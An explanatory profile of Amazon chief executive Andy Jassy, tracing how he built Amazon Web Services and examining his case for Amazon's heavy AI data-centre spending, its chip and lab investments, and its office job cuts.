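# Andy Jassy: from founding Amazon Web Services to running Amazon

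## Jassy's career up to becoming chief executive in 2021

Andy Jassy (born 1968) is the chief executive of Amazon, the American online retailer and technology company. He joined in 1997, when Amazon was still a bookseller, and succeeded its founder, Jeff Bezos, on July 5, 2021. For most of the time in between, he ran Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. AWS rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations over the internet, so they pay for what they use instead of owning the machines. It began renting out storage and servers in 2006. By the time Jassy left to become Amazon's chief executive, AWS had annual revenue of more than $50 billion and was the company's most profitable division.

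### Education and first years at Amazon

Jassy earned a degree in government at Harvard College, where he was also advertising manager of the student newspaper, *The Harvard Crimson*. In 1989 he argued in the paper that it should keep printing advertisements from Eastern Air Lines despite a labour dispute at the airline. He wanted to be a sportscaster, but stints at ABC Sports and Fox "ended in frustration", according to BusinessLIVE's *Who is Andy Jassy* (2021), a profile by Bloomberg News. He then managed projects at MBI, a collectibles company, and started and later closed a business with a colleague from there. He returned to Harvard for an MBA five years after his first degree.

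Jennifer Cast, then Amazon's marketing chief, found Jassy's CV in a pile from the business school's career office. He sat his last exam on a Friday in May 1997 and started work in Seattle the following Monday, a week before Amazon first sold shares to the public. He joined a tiny marketing department, which soon lent him to an effort to work out what Amazon should sell after books. Two classmates studied video and packaged software, while Jassy wrote the plan for music.

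Amazon then passed Jassy over as the first head of its CD business, and he later recalled being crushed and thinking about quitting. After about another year in marketing, he joined the music team and helped to lead it. Short profiles, such as Axios' *What to know about Amazon's new CEO* (2021), tend to leave out this setback and say that he led Amazon into the music business.

### Bezos's shadow

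Jassy nearly lost his job in the lean years around the dot-com crash, when Amazon purged its marketing department. Bezos stepped in, said "Not Andy", and made Jassy his first full-time "shadow", according to Brad Stone, a journalist who has written two books about the company. Stone told the story in Last Week in AWS's *Writing the Book(s) on Amazon with Brad Stone* and said he heard it from the executive who was Jassy's boss at the time.

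The formal title was technical assistant or technical adviser, and Amazon took the idea from Microsoft, where Bill Gates had such an assistant. *How Andy Jassy helped Amazon own the cloud* (Rao, 2015) dates the appointment to 2002. For about 18 months Jassy shadowed Bezos, sitting beside him in meetings and going alone to others where Bezos's presence might have disrupted the discussion. Ian Freed, who also held the post, remembered that Jassy would politely tell Bezos the truth and then suggest an alternative.

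Working as Bezos's shadow was decisive for Jassy's career. He had no engineering training and had until then worked in marketing and on Amazon's CD business. The role showed him problems across the whole company, and Bezos came to trust him. When Amazon's leaders wanted to know why software projects were taking so long, Jassy was assigned to find out.

### How AWS came about

In the early 2000s Amazon's website ran on a single large body of code. A change in one part could break another, so before each Christmas the company stopped engineers from adding features. Acquired's podcast history *Amazon Web Services* (2022) describes how Amazon fixed this by splitting its software into small services, each with its own team, that communicated only through application programming interfaces (APIs). An API is a documented point where one program can request data or work from another. Steve Yegge,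 an engineer who later left for Google, recalled that Bezos ordered every team to work this way and to design each interface so that outsiders could one day use it. The memo survives only in Yegge's paraphrase, which includes jokes.

Projects still ran late. Jassy found that managers expected a piece of software in three months, but engineers spent that time building just the storage or the database underneath it. Every team built its own version, without planning for reuse. In the summer of 2003, six or seven people met to discuss the problem. GeekWire's *AWS at 20* (2026), drawing on a talk Jassy gave at Harvard Business School in 2013, reports that someone in the room pointed out that Amazon was quite good at running such systems, and that if it was struggling, plenty of other companies probably were too.

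Jassy then gathered some of Amazon's best technical people to decide what to sell. They analyzed the big web applications of the day to see what each one needed, and listed storage, computing, databases and a network for delivering content quickly. Amazon would offer these as basic building blocks, which it called "primitives," and customers would combine them as they liked.

Amazon's executives make decisions based on written memos of no more than six pages, and Jassy is said to have adjusted the margins to make his fit. He asked for 57 people, an alarming number for a new project at the time. The memo had no financial forecast. "It could be a $1 million business or a $10 billion business," he said in a talk reported in *Out of Bezos's Shadow* (Huang, 2013). Rick Dalzell, the chief information officer, backed him, arguing that Amazon would always need data centres for itself and so would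 be making much of the investment anyway. Amazon approved the proposal in October 2003.

Amazon began selling storage on March 14, 2006, as Simple Storage Service (S3), at 15 cents per gigabyte per month. In August it released a test version of Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which rented out virtual servers, each a share of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer. According to AWS's launch post, *Amazon EC2 Beta*, each virtual server was equivalent to a machine with a 1.7 GHz processor and 1.75 GB of memory, and cost 10 cents an hour.

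At those prices, 100 gigabytes cost $15 a month, and ten servers running for a full day cost $24. The charge stopped when the customer switched the servers off. The usual alternative was to buy enough servers in advance for the busiest day imaginable, and to pay for software licences whether or not anyone used them. James Hamilton, then an engineer at Microsoft, tried S3 on his own credit card and built and tested a whole application for $3.08.

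Pay-as-you-go pricing moved the risk of idle machines from the customer to Amazon. "We had to buy a lot of infrastructure before we could monetize," Jassy said in 2013, and he called it "a little scary".

His staff were not convinced either. Speaking at Harvard Business School in September 2026, Jassy called the first few years the hardest of his career. *Dumbest question is the one you never ask, says Amazon CEO* (Pazzanese, 2026) quotes him as saying "None of us were sure it was going to work" and reports that he felt as if his best people came to his office every day to ask why they were doing this. Others support his account, which would otherwise deserve some suspicion because founders like to remember early doubters. Rahul Singh, one of the first engineers, remembers Jassy repeatedly telling meetings of four or five people that AWS could be a billion-dollar business. It had no revenue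 then, and Singh did not believe him. In 2013 Jassy described hour-long "therapy sessions" with a senior technical colleague who wanted reassurance about continuing.

Jassy also said in 2026 that AWS had a revenue run rate of $58 million in its first three years. An annualised run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. His three years must start in 2006, since AWS had almost nothing to charge for before then. His figure is hard to reconcile with analysts' 2015 estimate that AWS had grown roughly 40% a year since 2008. Working back from its 2015 sales at that rate gives about $600 million for 2008, ten times Jassy's figure. The analysts were guessing at sales that Amazon kept secret, so Jassy's figure is probably more accurate. If so, AWS started smaller and grew much faster than outsiders thought.

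### Three founding dates and several founders

Writers date the founding of AWS to 2002, 2003 or 2006, depending on what they count.

| Year | What happened | Who led the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | In July Amazon opens its product catalogue to outside developers under the name "Amazon.com Web Services" | Colin Bryar and Robert Frederick |
| 2003 | Jassy takes over web services, proposes a business renting out computing infrastructure and wins approval | Jassy |
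| 2004 | A message-queuing service appears in a test version; an office in Cape Town opens to build EC2 | Jassy in Seattle, Chris Pinkham in Cape Town |
| 2006 | S3 goes on sale in March; the EC2 test version follows in August | The same two groups |

Amazon celebrates 2006 as the start of AWS, which is correct for cloud computing as the term is now used. Pazzanese says Jassy was on the team that launched AWS in 2002, but this confuses two products. The 2002 service, which Bryar ran, let other websites show Amazon's goods and earn a commission. It did not rent out storage or servers. Bryar and Jassy swapped jobs in 2003, when Bryar succeeded Jassy as Bezos's shadow.

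Jassy and Bezos usually get the credit for the idea of Amazon Web Services, but several other people have a claim to part of it, starting with Bryar and Frederick. Frederick recalls that nearly all of Amazon's senior leaders opposed his and Bryar's plan to open the catalogue until Bezos overruled them. Tens of thousands of developers signed up within months, and Frederick says they were soon asking for storage and computing as well. Frederick has an interest in that version, but Dave Schappell, who worked with Jassy for years, also thinks this may have been the moment when "Andy's brain lit up", or Bezos's.

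The sharper dispute is over EC2. In 2003 Benjamin Black, who managed website engineering at Amazon, and his boss, Chris Pinkham, wrote a paper on standardising and automating the company's infrastructure. Near the end they suggested selling virtual servers to outsiders. Black told Network World, in *The myth about how Amazon's Web service started just won't die*, that Bezos approved the idea. Pinkham wanted to move home to South Africa, so Amazon let him open an office in Cape Town, where a small team built EC2 with little contact with Seattle. "I spent most of my time trying to hide from Bezos," Pinkham told Stone.

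Jassy disputes part of this account, which Stone published in *The Everything Store*. In a one-star review of the book on Amazon's site, Jassy wrote that the AWS proposal, which he drafted with help from several people, already included a computing service in September 2003, about a year before Pinkham moved. He agreed that Pinkham had played an integral role in defining and building EC2, but said Pinkham left before it launched.

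Both men could be right, since two groups in one company can easily reach the same idea in the same year. CloudPundit's *Origin story, Amazon EC2* linked to Black's story in 2009, six years before Amazon published any AWS results, so he did not make it up after AWS became famous. Jassy's memo might show which proposal came first, but Amazon could not find it when GeekWire asked in 2026. David Rosenthal, one of Acquired's two hosts, thinks the official story does not hold up because Jassy planned to launch the services together, but they came out one at a time, with the main database service arriving only in 2009. This is weak evidence, since software often runs late and Rosenthal grants that work on all the services may have begun at the same time.

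The software company CloudZero credits the proposal for S3 to Allan Vermeulen, an Amazon engineer who was also Bezos's first choice to run web services but turned the job down.

Jassy did not invent Amazon's cloud alone, and probably nobody did. He wrote the proposal that Amazon funded, hired the team and ran the business for 18 years, and none of the rival accounts contradicts this. The popular story that Amazon rented out spare servers it needed only at Christmas is wrong. Black calls it "totally false", and Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, has pointed out that AWS would have used up any such surplus within two months of launch.

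### Growth to 2021

The first customers were start-ups, including Dropbox and Airbnb, which had no data centres and could not afford to build them. Around 2008 Jassy asked John Rossman, a former Amazon executive who had become a consultant, whether large companies would ever be interested in AWS, and Rossman was doubtful. Netflix began moving its streaming to AWS the following year, although it competed with Amazon in video. In 2013 the Central Intelligence Agency signed a contract with AWS that became public only because a losing bidder sued. Jassy told Rao that companies then reasoned that if AWS was secure enough for the CIA, it was probably secure enough for them.

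AWS was also lucky that its rivals were slow. Microsoft did not announce its own cloud until October 2008 and did not fully open it until 2010, and Google offered nothing comparable to EC2 until 2012. Jassy said in 2015 that no one at AWS had imagined such a long head start.

Amazon did not report AWS's results separately until April 2015. The first figures showed quarterly sales of $1.57 billion and an operating profit of $265 million, a margin of about 17%, compared with 2% or 3% in retail. The results startled investors, and Amazon's shares rose 15%. The margin also exceeded Jassy's expectations; two years earlier he had predicted a "high-volume, low-margin business". The forecast in circulation for AWS's 2015 sales was about $6.3 billion, or four times the quarterly figure. That run rate was well below the year's total because AWS was growing fast, with sales of $2.1 billion in the third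 quarter and $2.4 billion in the fourth.

In April 2016 Amazon promoted Jassy from senior vice president to chief executive of AWS, a business he had led for more than a decade. Amazon had bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015. From 2018 Jassy also sat on a national commission on artificial intelligence. By 2020 AWS had almost 41% of the market for cloud infrastructure, more than double Microsoft's share, according to the research firm Gartner.

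As AWS grew, Jassy kept running it in much the same way. Teams presented ideas in written memos, and he held weekly reviews and received e-mails about every service disruption. Colleagues described his criticism as searing but not personal. Some also described a bottleneck, with teams spending weeks or months getting a document "Andy-ready". BusinessLIVE reported that some people at Amazon feared his method would fail across the whole company. Three people who had worked closely with him said he was behind AWS's lawsuits against employees who left for competitors, but Amazon denied this.

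### The succession

Amazon announced on February 2, 2021 that Jassy would succeed Bezos as chief executive and that Bezos would become executive chairman. That day, Vanian (2021) described Jassy in *Who is Amazon's new CEO, Andy Jassy?* as a key player who had worked largely in the background. In May, Adam Selipsky, one of Jassy's earliest recruits at AWS, returned from another company to run the cloud business. Jassy took over on July 5, exactly 27 years after Bezos founded Amazon.

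Jassy's pay package as chief executive was worth $212.7 million. Most of it was stock that vests over ten years, though news outlets treated it as one year's pay in their headlines. Spread evenly over ten years, the package comes to about $21 million a year at its reported value at the time, but the amount he receives depends on Amazon's share price.

In 2020, Jassy's last full year at AWS, a product director named Atul Deo proposed a service that would write computer code from requests in plain English. Deo later said that Jassy thought it sounded like a pipe dream. The proposed service was an example of generative AI, the name for AI models that produce text, code, images or actions in response to instructions. Developers first train such a model by using very large amounts of data to adjust its internal settings. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference, and it uses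 computing power every time someone asks a question. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.

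## Jassy's case for spending on AI, and the doubts about it

Jassy's first big problem as chief executive was Amazon's delivery network. The company had taken 25 years to build its warehouses, then doubled them in about 18 months during the pandemic. In roughly 20 months more it built a delivery operation the size of UPS, the American parcel carrier. Costs ran far above plan, and people told Jassy he had taken over at the worst possible moment. He recalled this in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy on the $220 Billion AI Buildout*, an October 2026 interview with Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The interview also contains a long defence of his AI spending, and 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026) gives much of it in Chinese.

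Jassy's team split Amazon's single national network of American warehouses into eight regions and moved stock closer to likely buyers, which shortened journeys, cut costs and sped up delivery. The idea had been eighth or ninth among the delivery team's priorities until the cost problem moved it up. Jassy now calls the bad timing a blessing. The episode is some evidence that Amazon can recover from building too fast, but warehouses stay useful while a company rearranges them. AI chips last five or six years, so there is less time to correct a mistake.

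### How AI took over the agenda

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The next year AWS introduced Bedrock, which lets customers use AI models from Amazon and other companies. Amazon announced its own family of models, Nova, at AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas in December 2024. CMSWire's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* is an interview from that conference with Garman, who had taken over AWS that June. Jassy promoted Nova mainly as cheap and fast. Amazon made a similar pitch for Ergo, a model with downloadable weights that it released on December 1, 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much.

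Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of work within two or three years, with most customers using several of them, so his plan does not depend on Amazon having the best one. He told investors that Bedrock could then become as large as EC2, the server-rental service that made AWS successful (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Amazon is less open to other companies' AI in its own store, where it has blocked Meta's shopping agent, a program that browses and buys for its user. Such agents could come between Amazon and its customers, who would not see the advertising on Amazon's pages if an agent did their shopping.

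Amazon also rebuilt Alexa, its voice assistant, around generative AI. Jassy promoted the new version, Alexa+, in a February 2025 Bloomberg interview, *Alexa+ Will Be Biggest, Best Use of Generative AI* (2025). He told Horowitz that Alexa had needed a new "brain", and that established companies that only patch AI onto old products may be uncompetitive in three to five years. By April 2025 Amazon was building more than 1,000 generative AI applications.

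All this requires data centres, and Amazon's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips) has nearly tripled in two years.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $78 billion | Spent |
| 2025 | $128 billion | Spent |
| 2026 | About $200 billion | Plan announced in February, defended in Jassy's April letter |
| 2026 | $220 billion | Plan as raised in July, repeated in October |

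The totals include robots and satellites as well as AI. They have also tended to exceed Amazon's plans. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) put that year's plan at around $100 billion. The $20 billion increase in July 2026 bought little or no extra computing power. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, attributes it to higher prices for memory and other components.

### Jassy's argument

In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy denied that Amazon was spending about $200 billion that year "on a hunch". His main evidence was that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of what the year's AWS spending would build. Much of it would not start to earn money until 2027 and 2028. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expected to double its total by the end of 2027, but it still could not meet all the demand. In October he told Horowitz that AWS had sold all its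 capacity for 2026, nearly all for 2027 and a good part for 2028, apart from the share it always reserves for customers who rent on demand.

He then separates the spending by how long each asset lasts. AWS has to start on land, buildings and power about two years ahead, but a building lasts about 30 years. It orders servers and network equipment only months ahead. Customers mostly sign five-year contracts for them, and the servers usually pay for themselves in about three years. If demand weakened, AWS could stop ordering servers and keep the buildings for later.

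Suppose AWS spends $4 billion on a building and $6 billion on the servers inside it (the split is illustrative). If the servers pay for themselves in three years, they bring in $2 billion a year after running costs. Years four and five of the customer's contract bring in another $4 billion, enough to cover the building, which still has 25 years of use left. But AWS spends most of the $10 billion before it sends the first bill, so the faster it grows, the worse its cash position looks. If the customer collapsed after three years, AWS would not have recovered the cost of the building.

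In his April 2025 letter, Jassy gave data centres a life of "at least 15-20 years", and a year later he made it more than 30. Spreading the cost of the $4 billion building over 30 years instead of 15 lowers it from $267 million a year to $133 million. But the servers cost $1.2 billion a year over five years, so the case depends mostly on keeping them in use.

Jassy compares long-term demand for AI computing to a barbell. At one end, a few AI labs consume enormous amounts of computing. At the other, companies use AI for simple savings in areas such as customer service and fraud detection. In the middle is the software that businesses already run in the cloud every day. Most of it does not use AI yet, but Jassy expects much of it to do so within five to seven years. The obstacle is the price of inference. 叶's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元* quotes him in English calling it "an order of magnitude too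 expensive". Companies would have to rewrite old programs to use AI chips, and few will do that if the result costs too much to run.

This is the most speculative part of the argument. If inference became ten times cheaper, AWS would need to sell ten times as much of it to keep the same revenue. Jassy is betting that use would grow by more than that, as it did when cloud computing became cheaper. Amazon's figures for the third quarter of 2026 offer some support. Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, and total use of the service, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), grew nearly 17-fold. This growth does not show that companies are rewriting their main systems.

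### Annapurna, Graviton and Trainium

Jassy aims to lower the price of inference by having Amazon make its own chips. He calls the 2015 purchase of Annapurna Labs one of the most successful in Amazon's history, though he admits that Amazon did not buy the company for generative AI.

Cloud servers originally spent part of their processing power dividing themselves into virtual machines, moving network traffic, managing storage and enforcing security. Annapurna was already working with Amazon on a card with its own chip to take over those jobs. The card developed into Nitro, which is now in every AWS server and leaves the main processor free for customers' work.

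Amazon next asked the Annapurna team to design a main processor. Intel then had almost no competition in server processors, and Jassy thought this gave it little reason to offer customers much more for their money. The new processor, Graviton, appeared in 2018 and uses designs from the British company Arm. Jassy says it delivers up to 40% more performance for the same money than processors of the type Intel makes. In April 2026 he wrote that 98% of EC2's thousand largest customers used Graviton, and that two big customers had asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for the year. Amazon turned them down because other customers needed it.

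Jassy saw the same pattern in AI chips, with Nvidia in Intel's place. He wrote in 2025 that AI did not have to be so expensive and that chips were "the biggest culprit" (quoted in CRN's *Andy Jassy*). Trainium is Amazon's chip for training and running AI models. Its second version offered about 30% better price-performance than comparable graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells. Jassy says the third version, which began shipping in early 2026, improves on the second by another 30% to 40%.

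Multiplied together, those gains give roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times as much computing per dollar as the chips that Trainium2 competed with, or a cost about 40% to 45% lower. That is a large saving for anyone running models all day, but far less than a tenfold reduction. If each generation of chips gave 35% more computing per dollar, Amazon would need about eight generations to reach a tenfold gain. Trainium alone will not lower costs enough to open up the middle of Jassy's barbell, so much of the reduction will have to come from better software and smaller models.

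Jassy expects Amazon's Trainium chips, at full scale, to save tens of billions of dollars of capital expenditure a year and add several percentage points to AWS's operating margin on inference. In April the chip business had an annualised run rate of more than $20 billion, but Amazon earns that money by renting out servers, so it is already part of AWS's sales. Jassy estimates that the chips would bring in $50 billion if a separate company sold them. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS in late 2027, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

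### Is Amazon paying its own customers?

Two of Trainium's largest customers are AI labs that Amazon has invested in. By the end of 2024 Amazon had committed $8 billion, to be paid in stages, to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* describes AWS as Anthropic's primary training partner. In April 2026 Amazon added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on AWS over ten years. In a larger deal announced that February, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion up front and the rest subject to conditions. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to a $38 billion AWS contract signed in 2025, and agreed to use Trainium.

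Critics object that the money goes in a circle. Amazon buys a stake in a lab, the lab spends the cash at AWS, and AWS reports the payments as sales and as proof of demand. Jassy replies that AI is a lasting change in the industry, that the market will have more than one winner, and that Amazon invests only where the technical collaboration is real.

The amounts suggest that the objection is partly right. If Amazon pays every instalment, it will have put $33 billion into Anthropic and $50 billion into OpenAI, in each case about a third of what the lab has promised to spend. The rest must come from other investors or from the labs' customers, and Jassy wrote in April that each lab's revenue run rate was reportedly approaching $30 billion. But Amazon's share could be larger at first. If OpenAI spreads its $138 billion evenly over eight years, it will spend about $17 billion a year, so Amazon's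 first $15 billion could pay for most of the first year.

The investments also affect Amazon's profits directly. In the third quarter of 2025 Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic holding. Without a similar gain a year later, its net income fell slightly even though operating income rose by more than 60%.

A greater worry than the circular payments may be that Amazon has tied both its investments and its data centres to the same few companies. At the end of September 2026, AWS had a backlog of $578 billion in work that customers had contracted for but AWS had not yet delivered. If both labs' commitments are counted in full, they make up about 40% of it. If a lab ran out of money, Amazon would have a worthless stake and unused servers at the same time. A slowdown in AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive has called for, might have the same effect.

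### What worries investors

In July 2025 investors feared that AWS was falling behind in AI. Amazon's shares were already dropping, despite good results, when a Morgan Stanley analyst spoke on the earnings call. Del Rey (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS' standing*, reports Jassy's long answer. By February 2026 investors were complaining instead that Amazon was spending too much, and its $200 billion spending plan sent the shares down by as much as 10% in after-hours trading. The shares rose more than 5% on the day of Jassy's April letter. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026) links the rise to the letter's new figures on AI revenue.

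Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on property and equipment. Amazon's fell from $38 billion in 2024 to $11 billion in 2025, Quartz reported. Over the twelve months to September 2026 it was minus $42.4 billion, according to third-quarter results from Amazon (2026). Operations brought in $168.3 billion, 29% more than a year before, but Amazon spent about $211 billion on property and equipment.

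Jassy had told shareholders in April to expect this, and he says the same happened during AWS's first wave of growth. But a company that was badly overbuilding would also have negative cash flow for the first year or two, so the figure doesn't show whether Amazon is overbuilding. AWS's growth and margins are better evidence, and for now they support Jassy's case. AWS sales rose 39.3% in the third quarter to $46.0 billion, the fastest growth in nearly five years, up from 24% at the end of 2025. Its operating income was $17.8 billion, a margin of about 39%, compared with about 35% a year earlier. The margin somewhat overstates AWS's profitability, because a company starts counting a server's cost against profit only when it puts the server to work.

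Critics most want to compare AI spending with AI revenue. Jassy put AWS's AI run rate at more than $15 billion in April 2026 and more than $25 billion in October. These figures aren't directly comparable with the much larger $220 billion of capital expenditure. The run rate comes from equipment that Amazon bought earlier, while the $220 billion buys assets that will earn money for five to 30 years, mostly from 2027 on, and some of it goes to warehouses and satellites. The run rate also leaves out ordinary storage and computing that customers buy because of their AI projects. But it is revenue before any costs, so it overstates what AI contributes towards paying for the buildings.

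Jassy prefers to compare AI with AWS's own early years. He wrote that AI's run rate after three years was nearly 260 times the $58 million AWS had reached at the same age. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is weak because AWS began with no customers, while its AI services started with AWS's existing data centres and many of the world's largest companies as clients.

His forecasts are a better test because they can be proved wrong. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Two years of 40% growth would raise today's run rate of $184 billion to about $360 billion. At the present margin, the additional sales would bring in almost $70 billion a year in operating profit, which would justify much of the spending. Reaching $1 trillion in ten years would require growth of about 18% a year, which is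 ambitious but imaginable. Reaching it in five would require 40% a year, which few businesses of anything like this size have achieved.

Investors were unconvinced. Amazon's shares fell 7% after it released its results on October 29, partly because total sales and earnings per share had missed expectations, D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had fallen sharply the same day over its own growth and spending. A week later the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5%. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, Reuters linked the drop to doubts about financing and about returns on AI investment. Jassy has not changed his position, and Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026.

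### Water, power and local opposition

Amazon also needs places that will accept its data centres, but residents and politicians have been resisting them. Jassy told Horowitz that much of the criticism was somewhere between myth and lies, and that the United States must not stop building and let China take the lead. He also said that golf courses use 200 times as much water as Amazon's data centres.

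The claim's figures are at least consistent with each other. Amazon's data centres used 2.5 billion gallons of water in a year (Hale, 2026, *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*). Two hundred times that is 500 billion gallons a year, or 2.7 billion every two days. But Jassy compares one company with a whole industry. A fair comparison would be between all golf courses and all data centres, or between one golf operator and Amazon. Amazon also says it uses less water per unit of electricity than the industry average, which would make its rivals' share of the industry's water use larger than their share of its electricity use. Amazon made the same kind of comparison in June 2026, when it said its data centres used 0.075% as much water as Americans pour on their lawns and gardens (Morales, 2026, *Amazon says its data centers consume only 0.075% of the water Americans*).

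National totals don't address the local complaint, because a town with a shrinking water supply has to worry about the data centre next door regardless of how much water golf courses use in other states. The 2.5 billion gallons also exclude the water that power stations use to generate the data centres' electricity.

Jassy has a stronger argument about the diesel generators that provide backup power. He said critics cite the pollution the generators would cause if they ran all the time, but they actually run for about ten hours a year, which is about 0.1% of the time. He also argued that America had underinvested in its grid long before AI, and that electricity prices had steadied or fallen in parts of Indiana, Georgia and Mississippi where Amazon had built. Prices there depend on much besides Amazon, so this does not show that data centres lower them. In October 2026 Amazon promised to spend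 more than $1 billion over five years on education, job training, water and energy projects in the communities that host its data centres.

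## Whether AI is shrinking Amazon's office workforce

Amazon has been cutting office jobs while spending more on data centres, and Jassy has given more than one account of why. His best-known statement on the subject is a memo he sent to all staff on June 17, 2025, which Amazon also published on its website. Jassy wrote that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, would search the web and summarise the results, do research, write code, spot anomalies and take over much of people's daily work. He expected there to be billions of them, in every company and every field.

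Jassy then wrote that Amazon would need fewer people for some of its present work and more for other kinds. He said it was hard to know where this would end up, but he expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years. That workforce is Amazon's office staff, about 350,000 of its 1.5 million employees. He gave no number, and almost any fall in office jobs before the end of the decade would fit his forecast, whatever the cause.

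Jassy advised employees to be curious about AI, take training, experiment with the tools and find ways to get more done with "scrappier teams". He wrote that those who embraced the change would be well placed, and recalled the lean teams he had worked on in 1997. Fortune (2025) reported that he repeated the forecast on CNBC soon afterwards and added that AI was making jobs more interesting by removing rote work.

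### The cuts since 2022

| When | Office jobs cut | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | About 27,000, in stages | Across the company |
| October 2025 | About 14,000 | Across the company |
| January 2026 | About 16,000 | Across the company |
| July 2026 | Undisclosed | The division that builds Amazon's own AI models |
| October 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Mainly the stores division, which runs the shopping site |
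| December 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources |

Amazon cut the 27,000 jobs before it offered AI as a reason for layoffs. Its workforce had doubled during the pandemic, and big technology and retail companies were cutting back their spending, according to 6abc's *Amazon cuts 16,000 jobs in the latest round of layoffs*.

Jassy next set out to cut management layers. In a September 2024 memo, he complained of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings" and of long lines of managers who each felt they had to review a topic before it could move forward. He told every senior leader to raise the number of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) per manager by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He also opened a "Bureaucracy Mailbox" for complaints about needless process and promised to read the e-mails himself.

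A unit could meet the target without layoffs. A unit with 100 managers and 700 other employees has seven employees per manager, and a 15% increase would raise that to about eight. It could reach that ratio by dismissing about 13 managers, moving 12 into non-management jobs, or hiring 105 more non-managers, though Jassy presumably did not intend the hiring option.

In the same memo, he ordered office staff back to their desks five days a week from January 2, 2025, with exceptions such as a sick child or a customer visit. He argued that people learn the company's culture, invent and teach each other more easily in person, and that 15 months of at least three days a week in the office had strengthened this view, but he gave no measurements. Confino (2024) reported that 523 AWS employees protested in a letter to Garman, the head of AWS, who had told staff that colleagues he had spoken to were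 enthusiastic about the order. The employees wrote that working remotely during the pandemic had proved they could be effective without being in the office most of the time.

Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, announced the 14,000 cuts on October 28, 2025. Most of the people affected had 90 days to look for another job at Amazon, Retail Dive reported. In her memo, Galetti gave fewer layers as a reason but also mentioned AI, which she called the most transformative technology since the internet and said was helping companies innovate much faster (quoted in Paoli (2025), *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). She did not mention AI in her January 2026 memo (Amazon, 2026), where she explained a further 16,000 cuts by saying that some teams had not finished reorganising in October. Together, the two rounds were the largest reduction in Amazon's history, as GeekWire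 noted, and came to 8% to 9% of the office workforce.

Galetti also wrote that broad cuts every few months were "not our plan". So far that has held, since the three later rounds were narrow, though they came in under five months. When Amazon cut jobs in its AI model division in July 2026, it told CRN that it was "sharpening our focus" (Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). The October round reached employees in the United States, India and Britain (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*). Amazon cut again on December 1, and a spokesman told KIRO 7 that it had adjusted some teams to deliver better on its priorities. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) notes that Amazon has not said AI caused the December cuts.

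### Culture, over-hiring, data centres or AI

Two days after the October 2025 announcement, Jassy told analysts on an earnings call that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He said the reason was culture. CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025) reports his explanation that a company growing as fast as Amazon did ends up with many more people and layers of management, and that those layers take decisions away from the employees who do the work. These include "two-way door" decisions, Amazon's term for ones that are easy to reverse and that front-line employees should make quickly.

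This does not contradict the June memo, which was a forecast for the next few years. Jassy had also been complaining about layers of management for more than a year. Del Rey (2025), who has followed Amazon closely, wrote that Bezos had handed Jassy a bloated and sometimes wasteful company, and that Jassy seemed comfortable cutting it back. In his April 2026 letter, published by Amazon, Jassy said that flattening the organisation had made decisions faster.

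But excess management layers can't explain every job loss. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters* cites layoff notices and former employees' posts showing that the cuts also included software engineers, scientists and recruiters, and an engineer who manages nobody doesn't add a layer. The wait for "Andy-ready" documents at AWS had also shown that layers weren't the only cause of delay.

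Over-hiring explains more of the cuts. Amazon's office headcount tripled between 2017 and 2022, GeekWire reported, citing The Information. If it peaked near today's 350,000, Amazon added roughly 230,000 office jobs in those five years, and the 57,000 jobs cut in the three big waves equal about a quarter of them. News stories more often quote the growth from 798,000 employees in 2019 to 1.5 million in 2025, but that figure includes warehouse workers and is a poor measure of office hiring. Over-hiring through 2022 explains the cuts of 2022 and 2023 well, but not why Amazon waited until late 2025 to make the larger ones.

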